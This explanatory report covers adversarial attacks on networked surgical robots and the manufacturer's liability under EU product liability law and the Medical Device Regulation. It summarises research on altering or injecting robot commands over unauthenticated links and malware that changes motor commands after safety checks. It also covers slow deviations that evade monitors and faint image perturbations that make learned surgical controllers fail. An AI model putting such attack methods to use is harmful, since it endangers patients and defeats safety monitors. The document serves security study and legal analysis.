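# Adversarial attacks on medical robots and the manufacturer's product liability

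## What are networked medical robots, adversarial attacks and product liability?

A surgical robot holds instruments inside a patient's body and moves them under computer control. Some, such as the bone-milling robot Robodoc, follow a plan the surgical team prepares before the operation. Others, such as the widely used da Vinci system, move as a surgeon steers them from a console (*Security Landscape for Robotics*, 2019). *Dissecting liabilities in adversarial surgical robot failures* (Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja, 2022), a study of Danish and European Union law, uses "surgical robot" only for the steered machines. This definition is convenient because a steered robot depends on commands that someone could interfere with on their way to it.

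An adversarial attack is an attempt to make a device fail, whether by breaking into it, altering its commands or feeding it deceptive inputs. If an attack injures a patient and nobody can find the attacker, the patient may seek compensation from the robot's manufacturer. Product liability law determines when a manufacturer, or certain other suppliers, must pay for harm caused by a defective product.

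### How a surgeon's movement reaches the instrument

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes the visible parts of a surgical robot in *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*. The surgeon sits at a console and views the operating field through a three-dimensional camera. A bedside cart carries the camera and three or four hinged arms with the instruments. A separate cart holds supporting equipment such as pumps and the light source.

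The RAVEN II, a two-armed research robot, is a clear example of how commands travel from the console to the arms. Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015) examined it at the University of Washington in *To Make a Robot Secure*. When the surgeon moves the controls, the console turns each movement into small digital messages, called packets, and sends about a thousand of them a second over a data link. Control software on the robot's side reads the packets and calculates how far each joint must turn to bring the tool to the commanded position. It repeats this calculation a thousand times a second and sends the results through an interface board to the motor controllers, which drive the motors.

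Information also flows the other way. Encoders, sensors that measure how far a motor has turned, send their readings to the control software so that it can correct each joint. Video and haptic (touch) information go back over the data link to the surgeon, who sees where the instrument is and decides on the next movement. The robot can correct a joint within milliseconds, but only the surgeon can tell that the instrument is heading for the wrong tissue, and only after it has begun to move.

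The RAVEN II also has protections against accidents. According to *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (2015), the robot starts up with its brakes on, an emergency stop button halts it immediately, and the control software checks for commands that would send more current to the motors than is safe. Commercial robots differ in detail, but *Can You Still See Me?* (2022) describes the same basic arrangement for teleoperated robots in general, including industrial ones, and treats the link between the controller and the control system as critical to safety.

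### Why the robot has a network connection

One purpose of connecting medical robots to a network is maintenance. A brochure from Intuitive (2023), the American company that makes the da Vinci surgical robot, says its online service is used for remote diagnostics, monitoring and software updates, and that only system logs leave the robot. Intuitive reports more than 9,000 internet-connected systems in its material for hospital buyers.

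On an early da Vinci, a cable carries the surgeon's commands from the console to the patient's cart, according to the summary of an FDA filing in Innolitics' *INTUITIVE SURGICAL DA VINCI SURGICAL SYSTEM, MODEL IS2000*. The summary in Innolitics (2020) describes a later version that allows remote access only to logs and diagnostics, with no remote control of surgical functions. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja therefore seem to go too far when they write that all surgical robots currently need a network connection to function properly, unless the cable counts as a network. Access to a maintenance connection does not by itself let an intruder move the instruments.

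Remote surgery removes that separation because the network then carries the commands themselves. Xinhua's *科学与健康丨跨越山海 远程机器人手术连通千里医患* (2026) reports that early in 2026 a surgical team in Beijing operated over a 5G mobile connection on the liver of a patient in Urumqi, about 3,000 kilometres away. In June, a Chinese robot for such operations became the first of its kind to receive the CE marking, which allows its sale throughout the European Union, according to Digi.no's *Kirurg opererte pasient 240 mil unna* (2026).

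The United States is at an earlier stage. *Telerobotic surgery is advancing around the world. Will the US embrace it?* (Kelly, 2026) describes companies that are still preparing for remote surgery to become a realistic option for more patients. In October 2026, a surgeon in Florida operated on a patient in a hospital 35 miles away (ABC News, *Doctor performs surgery on patient at hospital 35 miles away using robotics*, 2026). The operation was part of a study, which does not establish that the system is safe or effective (EconoTimes, *Florida Surgeon Performs Robotic Prostatectomy From 35 Miles Away*, 2026).

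### Safety failures and security failures

A surgical robot is a cyber-physical system, meaning that its software, network, sensors and moving parts work together, so a digital fault can have a physical effect. Engineers have long distinguished between safety failures and security failures. A safety failure comes from the machine itself or its surroundings, such as a badly calibrated motor, a worn gear or a network connection slower than the one the manufacturer tested. A security failure happens when somebody deliberately compromises the machine.

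A security failure in a surgical robot can become a safety failure in a few steps. An intruder alters a command on its way from the surgeon's console. The control software cannot detect the change and treats the command as the surgeon's own, so the motors move the instrument where the surgeon did not send it. The patient then faces the same danger as if a motor had been out of calibration.

Protections against accidents may not help much against attacks. A check on the motor current tests the size of a command, not its origin, so a false command of ordinary size could pass. Bonaci and colleagues found that an attacker could interrupt an operation by misusing the RAVEN II's emergency stop, which makes the robot safer in normal use. Attacks can also be indirect. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja imagine an attacker who takes over an internet-connected light bulb in the operating theatre and changes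 the lighting slightly, so that the robot's image recognition makes a mistake. Because nobody has touched the robot's software, an investigator who looked only at the robot would find what seems to be an ordinary safety failure.

The same two writers distinguish an attack from an adversarial failure, which is the failed state that a successful attack produces. Many attacks achieve nothing. The writers propose six categories of adversarial failure, some of which do not injure the patient, such as the theft of a surgeon's technique from recorded commands. A vulnerability differs from both an attack and a failure. It is the weakness that lets an attacker in, and it may exist in a robot for years without anyone using it.

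### Who can claim from whom

When a remote operation goes wrong, the possible defendants include the surgeon, the bedside team, the hospital and the manufacturer, according to *Remote robot-assisted surgery raises liability questions* (2025), a note by product safety lawyers at the British law firm Leigh Day. In *In the Hands of a Robot* (2023), Pai, Jeyaraman and colleagues expect these parties to blame one another and add that it is hard to tell a malfunction of the robot from a mistake in its use. The attacker is also liable, but a claim is worthless if the attacker is unknown.

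The hospital buys the robot, so the patient usually has no contract with the manufacturer and cannot rely on what the manufacturer promised in the sale. Product liability avoids this problem because the claim does not depend on a contract. Danish law allowed such claims well before there was any European legislation on the subject. In U.1960.576H, which Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja cite, two hospital patients succeeded against the manufacturer of the oxygen machines that had injured them.

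Two European directives set the main rules on product liability, and member states must write them into national law. The older one is the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985), or the 1985 Directive. Its replacement, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), or the 2024 Directive, applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A product is placed on the market when it is first supplied in the Union in the course of business, so that date determines which directive applies, not the date of the injury. Neither directive lets a manufacturer limit its liability to the injured person by contract.

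Any natural person may claim under the 2024 Directive, including a nurse struck by a robot arm. A hospital cannot claim under the Directive for income it loses while its robot is idle, and has to look first to its contract with the supplier.

### Strict liability and negligence

In a negligence claim, the patient would have to show that the manufacturer's conduct fell short of reasonable care, for example that its engineers left out a security test that competent engineers would have run. This is difficult for an outsider to prove because the evidence is in the company's own files.

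Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. The court examines the robot, and a manufacturer that took great care may still have to pay if the robot was defective and no defence applies. The preambles to both directives justify this on the ground that liability without fault is the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technological production fairly.

A manufacturer is not necessarily liable for every injury involving its robot. Weightmans' *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law* explains that under the British rules, a claimant need not prove fault but must prove a defect. Those rules are in the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which carried the 1985 Directive into British law and remains in force. Claimants can also sue in negligence or contract, according to Legal 500, a guide to law firms and legal systems. On 8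 October 2026, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, opened a consultation on changes to the 1987 Act. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, according to the Commission's *Product liability*, so the British position may change, though not soon.

In the United States, strict liability developed through court decisions. In the well-known case *Greenman v Yuba Power Products* (1963), the Supreme Court of California held that a man injured by a power tool could recover damages from its manufacturer without proving negligence. The American development influenced the 1985 Directive, but the two systems have since diverged on important points, including the test of defect.

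### What the patient has to show

A patient suing under either directive must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, and must bring the claim against a party the directive makes liable.

Damage is normally easy to prove. It includes personal injury and, under the 2024 Directive, medically recognised harm to psychological health. Compensation covers the resulting material losses, such as medical expenses and lost income. National law determines how to calculate these losses and whether to compensate for pain and suffering as well.

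A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires of it. The exact test differs between legal systems. When a robot works perfectly until somebody attacks it, most of the argument is about whether it was defective.

The causal link must connect that particular defect to that particular injury. Suppose a robot's command channel is open to intruders, but the artery tears because the surgeon misjudged its position. The claim against the manufacturer fails, even though the robot may be defective and the patient is injured. In an attack case, the patient therefore has to show that an intruder used the weakness and that this caused the injury.

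The main liable party is the manufacturer, which can also mean a company that sells the robot under its own name. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the European Union, the patient can also claim from the importer, for example when a European patient is injured by a robot made in China or the United States.

Both directives still allow other claims under national law. According to Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja, Denmark's general claim for compensation outside contract has four conditions: someone who is liable, damage that can be quantified, a link between the two, and the adequacy of that link. A patient who proves the first three can still lose if the court finds the connection between the defendant's carelessness and the injury too weak in law.

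### An example case

In this invented case, a manufacturer places a surgical robot on the European Union market in January 2027, and a hospital buys it. The surgeon's commands travel from the console to the robot over the hospital's network. In April the manufacturer learns that the command channel accepts altered messages because the robot cannot check that a command arrives as the console sent it, but it issues no update. In June an intruder on the hospital network, whom nobody ever identifies, alters the commands during an operation, and an instrument tears an artery. The patient survives, with losses of €200,000. The robot's log records only a fault code for the incident.

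Manufacturers do learn of weaknesses after sale. For example, an August 2024 notice in Intuitive's *Product Vulnerability Reporting* concerns a Windows flaw that the company found during routine monitoring. The unprotected command channel, however, is not taken from any robot on sale. According to Intuitive's *da Vinci OnSite Site Survey Questionnaire*, the da Vinci has a built-in firewall and authenticates the link to the manufacturer's servers, at least for its maintenance connection.

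Three variants each change one part of the story.

- **Variant A.** The manufacturer sold the robot in 2024, so the 1985 Directive governs the claim, although the attack still takes place in June 2027.
- **Variant B.** The manufacturer issued an update in May 2027 that would have closed the weakness, but the hospital did not install it. Hospitals do have a hand in such work: on the newest da Vinci their own staff can process software updates over the network, as Intuitive announced.
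- **Variant C.** Nobody, the manufacturer included, knew of the flaw before the attack.

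## How can an attack on a medical robot injure a patient, and has it happened?

Researchers have shown in the laboratory that an attacker can move a surgical robot's instruments against the surgeon's commands. Documented attacks on hospitals and device makers have led to stolen data, interrupted services and postponed treatment. It is harder to establish whether an attacker has ever physically injured a patient through a medical device, partly because an attack can look like an ordinary malfunction.

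### Six kinds of adversarial failure

Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja sort adversarial failures by what the attacker does to the robot. In a manipulation attack, the attacker secretly changes instructions somewhere in the system, so that an instrument jumps, makes an unintended movement or stops. When an attacker subverts control, the robot follows the attacker's commands instead of the surgeon's. In a reprogramming attack, the attacker changes the robot's own software. An attacker who poisons the feedback loop falsifies the camera picture or the sensor readings without changing the commands, so a competent surgeon may make a harmful movement.

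Two other categories of failure do not involve moving an instrument. In one, trade secret theft, an attacker collects the surgeon's commands over time to reconstruct the surgeon's technique. The last category, software vulnerabilities, covers any weakness that an attacker can use. This category fits poorly with the paper's definition of a failure as the failed state that an attack produces, because a robot with an unused weakness still works.

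The categories also overlap. In the example case, an intruder on the hospital network alters commands on their way to the robot. This is manipulation because the instructions change, but the paper also gives altered messages between console and robot as an example of subverted control.

In discussing a lawsuit under Danish law, Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja name three failures that could injure a patient: manipulation, subverted control and poisoned feedback. They don't explain why they leave out reprogramming. The omission is hard to reconcile with the rest of their analysis, where they call the possible severity of reprogramming a cause for concern. In discussing the Medical Device Regulation, the European Union's safety rules for such devices, they exclude trade secret theft and software vulnerabilities but say every other failure they consider can directly cause physical harm.

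Perhaps they left reprogramming out because they knew of no practical example on a surgical robot. They may also have seen it as a way to cause the other failures, since altered software injures a patient by producing a false movement or a false picture. Neither reason justifies leaving it off the list in a lawsuit. If someone changes the control software and an artery tears, the patient has the same injury as in the example case.

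The paper lists criminals, terrorists, states, disgruntled employees and competing manufacturers as possible attackers, but it rules out injurious attacks by employees and competitors on the ground that neither would intend to injure anyone. This reasoning is also doubtful, because an employee who only wants to stop the robot may do so while an instrument is inside a patient.

### Attacks through nearby devices

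An attacker may reach the robot indirectly, through one or more intermediate devices, in what is called a stepping-stone attack. The compromised light bulb that Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja imagine is one such device. Each additional device makes the attacker harder to trace.

The danger depends on how the robot uses information about its surroundings. If software uses the camera picture to guide an instrument, a change in the lighting can alter the instrument's movement. If the picture only goes to a surgeon, the surgeon may notice the change. An attacker could also slow the hospital network through another machine, which would make a remotely steered robot respond late even though nobody had altered a command.

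### The RAVEN II experiments on the data link

In 2015, Bonaci and colleagues tested what an attacker on the network could do to the RAVEN II research robot. They connected the console to the robot through a network hub and added an attacking computer that could read the messages, change them or send its own. Twenty engineering and computer science students used the robot to move three rubber blocks from one side of a pegboard to the other, a simplified form of a standard exercise for surgeons. The researchers relied on an earlier finding that surgeons and non-surgeons perform similarly in such simple tasks once they are proficient.

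Some of the attacks only disrupted the flow of messages. When a little over half of the surgeon's messages were lost at random, the robot was still operable, but grasping became difficult. When 90 per cent were lost, it was almost unusable. Delay slowed the participants severely. One finished the task in 33 seconds without delay but needed 745 seconds when the delay varied between 300 and 700 milliseconds. Such attacks can lengthen an operation, which carries its own risks, but they do not send an instrument where the surgeon did not direct it.

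Other attacks changed the content of the commands, for example by reversing the instruments' grasp or swapping the left and right arms. Most of these changes were noticeable at once. The least noticeable were changes of position within the robot's permitted range, as in the example case. Larger changes reached the robot's limit on motor current, which slowed the arms. Of the five participants who gave detailed responses, four appear to have noticed the attacks. All five finished the task and adapted within about a second and a half, even when the arms were completely reversed. Random combinations of changes still made participants drop blocks or move the arms out of the permitted area.

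Even if an operator adapts in only a second and a half, the console sends about 1,500 messages in that time. The operator can pick up a dropped rubber block, but the first false movement near an artery may injure the patient.

Bonaci and colleagues also took over the robot completely. After observing the traffic, they sent their own messages, which the robot carried out while ignoring the surgeon's. A single message triggered the emergency stop, and they could keep the robot from restarting by repeating it. These attacks worked because the robot had no authentication, meaning it accepted any valid message without checking that it came from the surgeon's console.

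The missing encryption would have required few computing resources. When the researchers encrypted the traffic on an ordinary computer, they found no noticeable increase in processor use and about 3,000 kilobytes of extra memory use. They recommended authenticating every message as the minimum for any robot that operates over a public network. They were less confident about encrypting the video, because it contains a lot of data and must be shown without delay. Encryption also does not prevent an attacker from blocking or delaying messages.

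It is uncertain how far the results apply to an operating theatre. The experiments involved no surgeon and no tissue, the participants knew that attacks might come, and the attacking computer was already on the network. According to the University of Washington, the RAVEN II was not in clinical use and did not have FDA approval. Bonaci and colleagues expected false feedback to be harder to produce and harder to detect than false commands, but they did not report an experiment in which they falsified the surgeon's picture, so their work left this dangerous failure largely untested.

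### Altered motor commands

Encrypting the data link does not help if the attacker is already inside the robot's control computer. In *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots*, Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2016) assumed an attacker who had placed malicious software on the computer that controls a RAVEN II, either as an insider or by breaking in through the hospital network.

The robot's software checked each motor command against fixed safety limits, but nothing checked the command again at the interface board in front of the motors. The malicious software altered commands after the first check and before they reached the board, which made the robot's arms jump by a few millimetres within a few milliseconds. In some tests the jump broke cables on the robot. Small, brief errors had no lasting effect because the controller corrected them in its next cycles. The researchers expected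 that a jump could have torn or perforated tissue if the instruments had been inside a patient.

This experiment also weakens the argument for leaving reprogramming out of a lawsuit. The attackers left the robot's control program intact but added software to the control computer that changed what the program's commands did.

Alemzadeh and colleagues then built a detector that models the physics of the robot's motors and of the three joints that position the instrument. It calculates where each command would move the instrument. If the command would cause an unsafe jump, the system can block it before it reaches the motors. The detector treats a jump of more than one millimetre within one or two milliseconds as unsafe, a limit chosen with advice from expert surgeons. The calculation took about a hundredth of a millisecond, well within the robot's control cycle of one millisecond.

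The researchers compared the detector with the robot's existing checks in 3,286 simulated runs. Accuracy in the table is the share of all runs that each method classified correctly.

| Attack | Method | Accuracy | Harmful runs detected | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered surgeon's inputs | Physical model | 88.0% | 89.8% | 12.4% |
| Altered surgeon's inputs | Existing checks | 84.6% | 53.3% | 7.7% |
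| Altered motor commands | Physical model | 92.0% | 99.8% | 11.8% |
| Altered motor commands | Existing checks | 90.7% | 81.0% | 4.6% |

The model's average accuracy of 90 per cent is only slightly better than that of the existing checks, but it detected far more of the harmful runs, often before the arm moved. It also had a higher rate of false alarms. If every alarm stops the robot, frequent false alarms interrupt operations and create a new danger.

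In *Smart Malware that Uses Leaked Control Data of Robotic Applications* (Chung, Li and colleagues, 2019), several of the same researchers again demonstrated threats to the RAVEN II and proposed a "safety engine" as protection.

### Movements too slow to detect

A detector that looks for sudden jumps can miss a slow deviation. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (Zhang, Afroze and colleagues, 2026) measured how small a deviation a monitor could detect. Its benchmark was one millimetre, the largest deviation that earlier work treats as acceptable in abdominal and keyhole surgery.

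The researchers first falsified the joint positions that the robot reports. They counted a change as detectable if their detector scored an altered stretch of recording higher than a clean one nine times out of ten. A sudden change was detectable from 0.14 millimetres at the instrument's tip. A change spread over about a quarter of a second was detectable only from 1.30 millimetres, which is beyond the tolerance.

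Even these figures overstate how well a working monitor would perform, because it has to decide when to raise an alarm. It makes four or five decisions a second, or 15,850 in an hour of surgery, so a false alarm rate of one in a thousand would mean about 16 false alarms an hour. When Zhang and colleagues capped the number of false alarms, they found no usable setting for any of the patterns they tested on the reported positions. This undercuts the more hopeful claim in the paper's summary that a monitor can detect a sudden change well below one millimetre.

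The researchers also tested whether false commands could be detected by comparing the position the controller requested with the position the arm reached. This revealed a false motor command at 0.53 millimetres but a false position command only at 2.85 millimetres. The arm moves accurately to the false position, so the two values agree again after a brief lag. A more precise robot therefore makes a false position command harder to detect. The robot in the example case also follows the altered message exactly, so a monitor that checks only movement may not detect the attack. Checking where the command came from is better protection.

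Detecting very slow changes requires a comparison over hours. With an external sensor on one joint, Zhang and colleagues could detect a drift of 0.65 millimetres. They found that an attacker who knew how the sensor readings relate could evade this test by altering both readings.

These findings are based on recordings of normal operation, to which the researchers added simulated interference. They had to calculate how the arm would have moved in response to the false commands. They also point out that a surgeon can see the effects of a false command on the screen, so the patient doesn't depend on the monitor alone. That additional protection is lost when the robot works without a surgeon's continuous control.

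### Attacks on surgical AI

An attacker can also make a machine-learning model produce a wrong output while the software runs as written. An adversarial example is an input, such as an image, altered to cause such an error. The change can be too small for a person to notice.

*Impact of Adversarial Examples on Deep Learning Models for Biomedical Image Segmentation* (2019) showed that altered images of skin lesions and of the optic disc in the eye can make segmentation models mark the wrong areas. These models outline parts of an image, such as a skin lesion. The harms that concerned the researchers included insurance fraud. A wrong outline may also lead to a wrong diagnosis, but a doctor still has a chance to catch the error before it affects the patient.

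A learned controller removes that step. It is a neural network, trained on recorded human demonstrations, that turns a camera picture directly into a movement. According to Zhang and colleagues, one such system has independently completed a gallbladder removal on a lifelike patient model. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* as the first study of adversarial attacks on learned surgical controllers. Their attacks alter the video on its way to the controller, not the robot's commands.

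The researchers used a da Vinci research robot and three types of controller. In one task, the robot picked a piece of foam, representing dead tissue, from a soft artificial wound and put it in a container. In the other, it pushed a surgical needle through artificial tissue. One attack added the same faint pattern to every picture. Another calculated a new pattern for each picture, and a third made changes that resembled ordinary variations in brightness or contrast.

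Without an attack, the controllers succeeded in 70 to 90 per cent of the foam trials and 50 to 70 per cent of the needle trials. Similarly faint random noise made little difference. When the aim was only to disrupt the task, both types of attack that adapted to each picture reduced every controller's success rate to zero in both tasks. Across 620 physical trials, the attacks cut success by 61 per cent on average. In some of the failures, the gripper overshot its target or the needle snapped.

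Jin and colleagues also tried to steer the instrument in a direction of their choice, which would be more alarming. The lighting-like attack shifted the chosen joint in the intended direction by 0.2 to 4.6 per cent of its normal movement at each step. The other two attacks had almost no effect on direction or pushed the joint slightly the wrong way. Small shifts can add up over many steps, but the experiments give much stronger evidence that an attacker can make the controller fail than that an attacker can steer the instrument.

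A surgeon is supposed to supervise such a controller and stop it in time. In an informal test, nine students watched recordings of the attacked foam task and pressed a key when they noticed something wrong. They took 1.8 to 6.3 seconds on average, depending on the attack. By then the gripper was 12 to 43 millimetres from where it would otherwise have been, more than ten times the tolerance that Zhang and colleagues use. Surgeons may do better than students, although the students knew to look for anomalies.

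The defences did not work well. Compressing the images removed most of the effect of the fixed pattern but did nothing against the lighting-like changes. Training the controller on attacked images lowered its success rate from 90 to 30 per cent when there was no attack, so a manufacturer could hardly sell a robot with that defence. These figures come from ten trials per condition, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

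Nobody yet uses the controllers in this study on patients, and the attacker knew the controller's internal settings and usually its training data. An attack resembling a lighting change, designed for one controller, still disrupted another that performed the same task, but attacks did not transfer well between tasks.

The results lend some support to the light bulb scenario, since a learned controller can fail when the picture changes in ways that resemble a change in lighting. But Jin and colleagues altered the digital video and adapted the change to each picture. No one has tested whether a lamp in the room could have the same effect.

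### Implants, pumps and other hospital devices

A device without a moving arm can also injure a patient. Research reviewed by Bonaci and colleagues showed that attackers could wirelessly read private information from pacemakers and implantable defibrillators and change settings that directly affect the patient's health. Alemzadeh and colleagues cite similar work on insulin pumps. The danger comes from the treatment the device delivers, such as a wrong dose of insulin or a missing electrical impulse. It also lasts longer than the danger from a surgical robot, which is limited to the operation, when a surgical team is present. A patient lives with a pacemaker or a pump day and night, usually with no professional watching.

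Weaknesses also turn up in equipment that hospitals already use. Alemzadeh and colleagues describe an investigation in which Essentia Health, an American health system, found that the internal firewalls protecting surgical robots could crash during a security scan and leave the robots open to unauthorised access. This finding is important for the question of defect because it concerns robots in hospitals rather than a research machine. Access to a robot's internal network is only one step towards controlling its instruments, however, and the report does not describe an attack on a patient.

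Intruders have gone further with less conspicuous devices. The security company TrapX found that attackers had taken over a blood gas analyser, an X-ray machine and an image archive to open backdoors into hospital networks. Through the analyser they stole patient records, and they showed no interest in what it did to patients. Such a break-in still puts a surgical robot on the same network at risk, because it gives an intruder the starting position that the RAVEN II experiments assumed.

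### The record of incidents

The 2026 attacks on device makers show the need to distinguish a company's computers from its products. A Thai news report by Posttoday (2026), drawing on a list by the trade publication MedTech Dive, names 11 medical technology companies that disclosed attacks or unauthorised access by early September. They include Abbott, Boston Scientific, Medtronic, Stryker and Intuitive.

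At Intuitive, an intruder used a deceptive message to obtain an employee's account, then entered internal business applications and gained access to customer contact details and to employee and company data. Intuitive stated that its surgical robots continued to work normally because they run on a separate network from its business systems. Medtronic also stated that it had found no effect on its products or on patient safety. Both companies have an interest in reassuring hospitals, but Intuitive's explanation is plausible because access to a company's customer database does not in itself give an intruder access to a robot in an operating theatre.

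An attack on Stryker in March affected patients more directly. It disrupted the company's Microsoft systems worldwide and delayed orders and deliveries, so some procedures that needed patient-specific products had to be postponed. Stryker said the products themselves remained safe and functional. Postponing an operation can harm a patient, but that is not an injury caused by a defective device.

Malicious software has also reached the devices themselves. Alemzadeh and colleagues mention recalls and reports to the FDA in which viruses had infected imaging systems and interrupted treatment. They describe these as random attacks, meaning that no one had chosen the machines as targets.

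None of these incidents is a proven case of an attacker physically injuring a patient through a medical device. The experiments could not have injured a patient, because they used pegboards, simulations, recordings and artificial tissue. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja wrote in January 2022 that Denmark had no publicly recorded adversarial failure of a surgical robot. Such a failure could have occurred without being recorded, since a case enters the record only if somebody recognises it as an attack and makes it public.

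### Why an attack could pass for a malfunction

Surgical robots also move unexpectedly when no one has attacked them. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) analysed 10,624 reports made to the FDA from 2000 to 2013, including 8,061 of malfunctions, 1,391 of injuries and 144 of deaths. American surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic procedures in that period, so the great majority had no reported problem. From 2007 to 2013, the rate of injuries and deaths stayed at about 83 per 100,000 procedures. A 2026 review, *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, still treats the 2016 study as the most comprehensive analysis of such events.

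The most relevant group consists of 1,078 reports of unintended instrument operation, with 52 injuries and two deaths. Only some of these reports describe instruments that moved without a command from the surgeon or could not be stopped. The group also includes instruments that the system did not recognise or that would not open or close.

Another 536 reports concerned system errors, in which the robot's safety mechanisms usually stopped it. In 330 of these cases, the surgical team had to continue without the robot. An attacker who triggered the emergency stop, as Bonaci and colleagues did, would leave the team in a similar situation. A further 275 reports described lost or blurred video, which a crude attack on the surgeon's video feed might also cause.

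The reports often give little information about the cause. Alemzadeh and colleagues reviewed a sample of 86 deaths by hand and found no stated cause for 27 of them. They grouped the stated causes into the risks of surgery, technical problems with the robot and mistakes by the surgical team, with no group for attacks. An attack would most likely have been classed as a technical problem, because the surgeon who saw the instrument jump and the company that received the complaint might have had no reason to suspect an intruder.

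The database is also incomplete. Individual hospitals had published malfunction rates averaging 3 per cent of procedures, about six times the rate in the FDA reports. Manufacturers and distributors supplied 98 per cent of the reports. The total may therefore understate how often robots malfunction, and it cannot show how often an attack caused a malfunction.

In *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (2024), Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues examined FDA reports from 2017 to 2021 on robots for hip replacement. Of 546 events, 304 were hardware failures during the operation. Ordinary faults evidently still occur in newer equipment.

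Homa Alemzadeh led both the study of FDA reports and the experiments with altered motor commands. She and her colleagues drew on the first study in the second, pointing out that accidental faults had already caused unexpected movements, torn tissue and bleeding, and that an attack could cause the same injuries without anyone recognizing it as an attack. This is a persuasive argument that an attack could be mistaken for a malfunction, but it is not evidence that this has happened.

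In the example case, the instrument moved without the surgeon's command and the log contains only a fault code. An investigator who knows how many ordinary malfunctions appear in the FDA figures would reasonably suspect a mechanical or electrical fault first, and would need specific evidence from the robot or the network to conclude otherwise.

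## What protection against attack does medical device regulation require?

Both the European Union and the United States require the manufacturer of a networked medical device to protect it against intruders before sale and to deal with weaknesses found later. The manufacturer must assess its device's risks and show that its precautions are adequate, but neither jurisdiction prescribes a particular defence, such as authenticated commands. Much of the practical detail is in non-binding guidance.

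In the European Union, these duties come mainly from *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since May 2021. Unlike the product liability directives, it binds manufacturers without national legislation. A surgical robot must meet the safety and performance requirements in Annex I before it can carry the CE marking. For all but the lowest-risk devices, an independent assessment organisation, known as a notified body, must also take part in the checks before sale.

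### Managing risk throughout the device's life

Section 3 of Annex I requires the manufacturer to have a risk management system and keep it up to date for as long as the device exists. The manufacturer must identify known and foreseeable hazards, estimate the risks of intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and eliminate or control those risks. It must also revise this work based on what it learns after sale.

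Section 4 ranks the precautions, with safe design first, protective measures such as alarms second, and warnings and training last. In the example case, the robot cannot detect whether a command has been altered. If the manufacturer could have built that check into the robot, a line in the manual telling hospitals to secure their networks would not be enough. Bonaci and colleagues encrypted the RAVEN II's traffic using little computing power, so a claim that such protection was impractical would need good evidence.

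Article 83 requires the manufacturer to carry out post-market surveillance, which means actively collecting and analysing data on the device's safety throughout its lifetime. If the data show a need for corrective action, the manufacturer must take it and inform the authorities. Under Article 10(12), which is stricter, a manufacturer that has reason to believe its device does not meet the MDR must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it. In the example case, the manufacturer learned of the open command channel in April and had done nothing by June, which is hard to reconcile with either article.

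The duty to report is less clear. Manufacturers must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 10 if a patient has died or suffered an unexpected serious deterioration in health. But the MDR defines an incident mainly as a malfunction or a deterioration in the device's performance, and a robot with a weakness that no one has exploited still performs as before. The torn artery in June is clearly reportable, but it is debatable whether the discovery in April was reportable on its own. However, a manufacturer that issues a safety update to prevent serious incidents must report the update.

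The robot in variant A, sold in 2024, may have reached the market under a certificate from the older device directive, because the European Union has repeatedly extended the transitional period for such devices. In that case, its design would not have had to meet Annex I. The MDR's rules on surveillance and incident reporting still apply to these older devices.

### The software and IT security requirements

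Three provisions of Annex I expressly address security. Section 17.2 requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, taking into account risk management, "including information security", and verification and validation. Section 17.4 requires them to set out the minimum hardware, network characteristics and IT security measures that the software needs to run as intended, including protection against unauthorised access. Section 18.8 requires the device itself to protect, as far as possible, against unauthorised access that could stop it from functioning as intended.

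The MDR does not define the state of the art. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja take it to include regular updates and maintenance, but to exclude anything the industry does not know or would not expect of a manufacturer. They add that manufacturers cannot be expected to defend against nation states, which are too powerful. The first limit is sensible, but the second goes too far, because section 17.2 concerns the quality of the software and does not distinguish between attackers. A foreign intelligence service that altered commands on an unauthenticated channel would be using a weakness that an ordinary criminal could also have used and that competent engineers know how to fix.

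Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja also worry that section 17.4 lets manufacturers set their own standards, which may be too low to stop the more dangerous attacks. Section 17.4 alone would allow this, but it mainly covers the conditions under which the software runs. A manufacturer that requires too little of the hospital's network must still ensure that the robot meets sections 17.2 and 18.8.

### How guidance reads security into safety rules

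Most of Annex I is about safety and does not mention attackers. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Cybersecurity for medical devices* (2019, revised July 2020) applies these safety rules to attacks. The group consists of member state representatives and is chaired by the European Commission. The guidance relies on the MDR's definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity, whatever the cause. A security weakness that could harm a patient is therefore a safety risk, and the manufacturer must include it when applying the general rules on safe design, acceptable risk and single faults.

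The group points out that security measures can themselves be dangerous. Weak access control might let an intruder change how an implanted heart device works, but very strict control might keep a doctor out of the same device in an emergency. Blanking a screen protects a patient's data but is a bad idea if the screen shows vital signs during a procedure. The manufacturer therefore has to run two linked assessments. Any security risk or measure that could affect safety goes into the safety assessment, and any safety measure that could affect security goes into the security assessment. The safety file can use general entries, such as loss of service or the running of unauthorised code, instead of listing every possible method of attack, as long as the method does not change the hazard.

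The group interprets misuse more boldly. It assumes that if a vulnerability can be exploited, somebody may eventually find and exploit it, and so treats the vulnerability as an enabler of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". This brings attacks within the wording of section 3. The interpretation is useful but not obviously right, since misuse in safety law normally means a mistake or shortcut by the person operating the device, as in the guidance's own example of plugging an unsecured memory stick into a medical system. A court that rejected this interpretation could still rely on the duty to identify foreseeable hazards and on section 18.8, which both apply regardless of who causes the problem.

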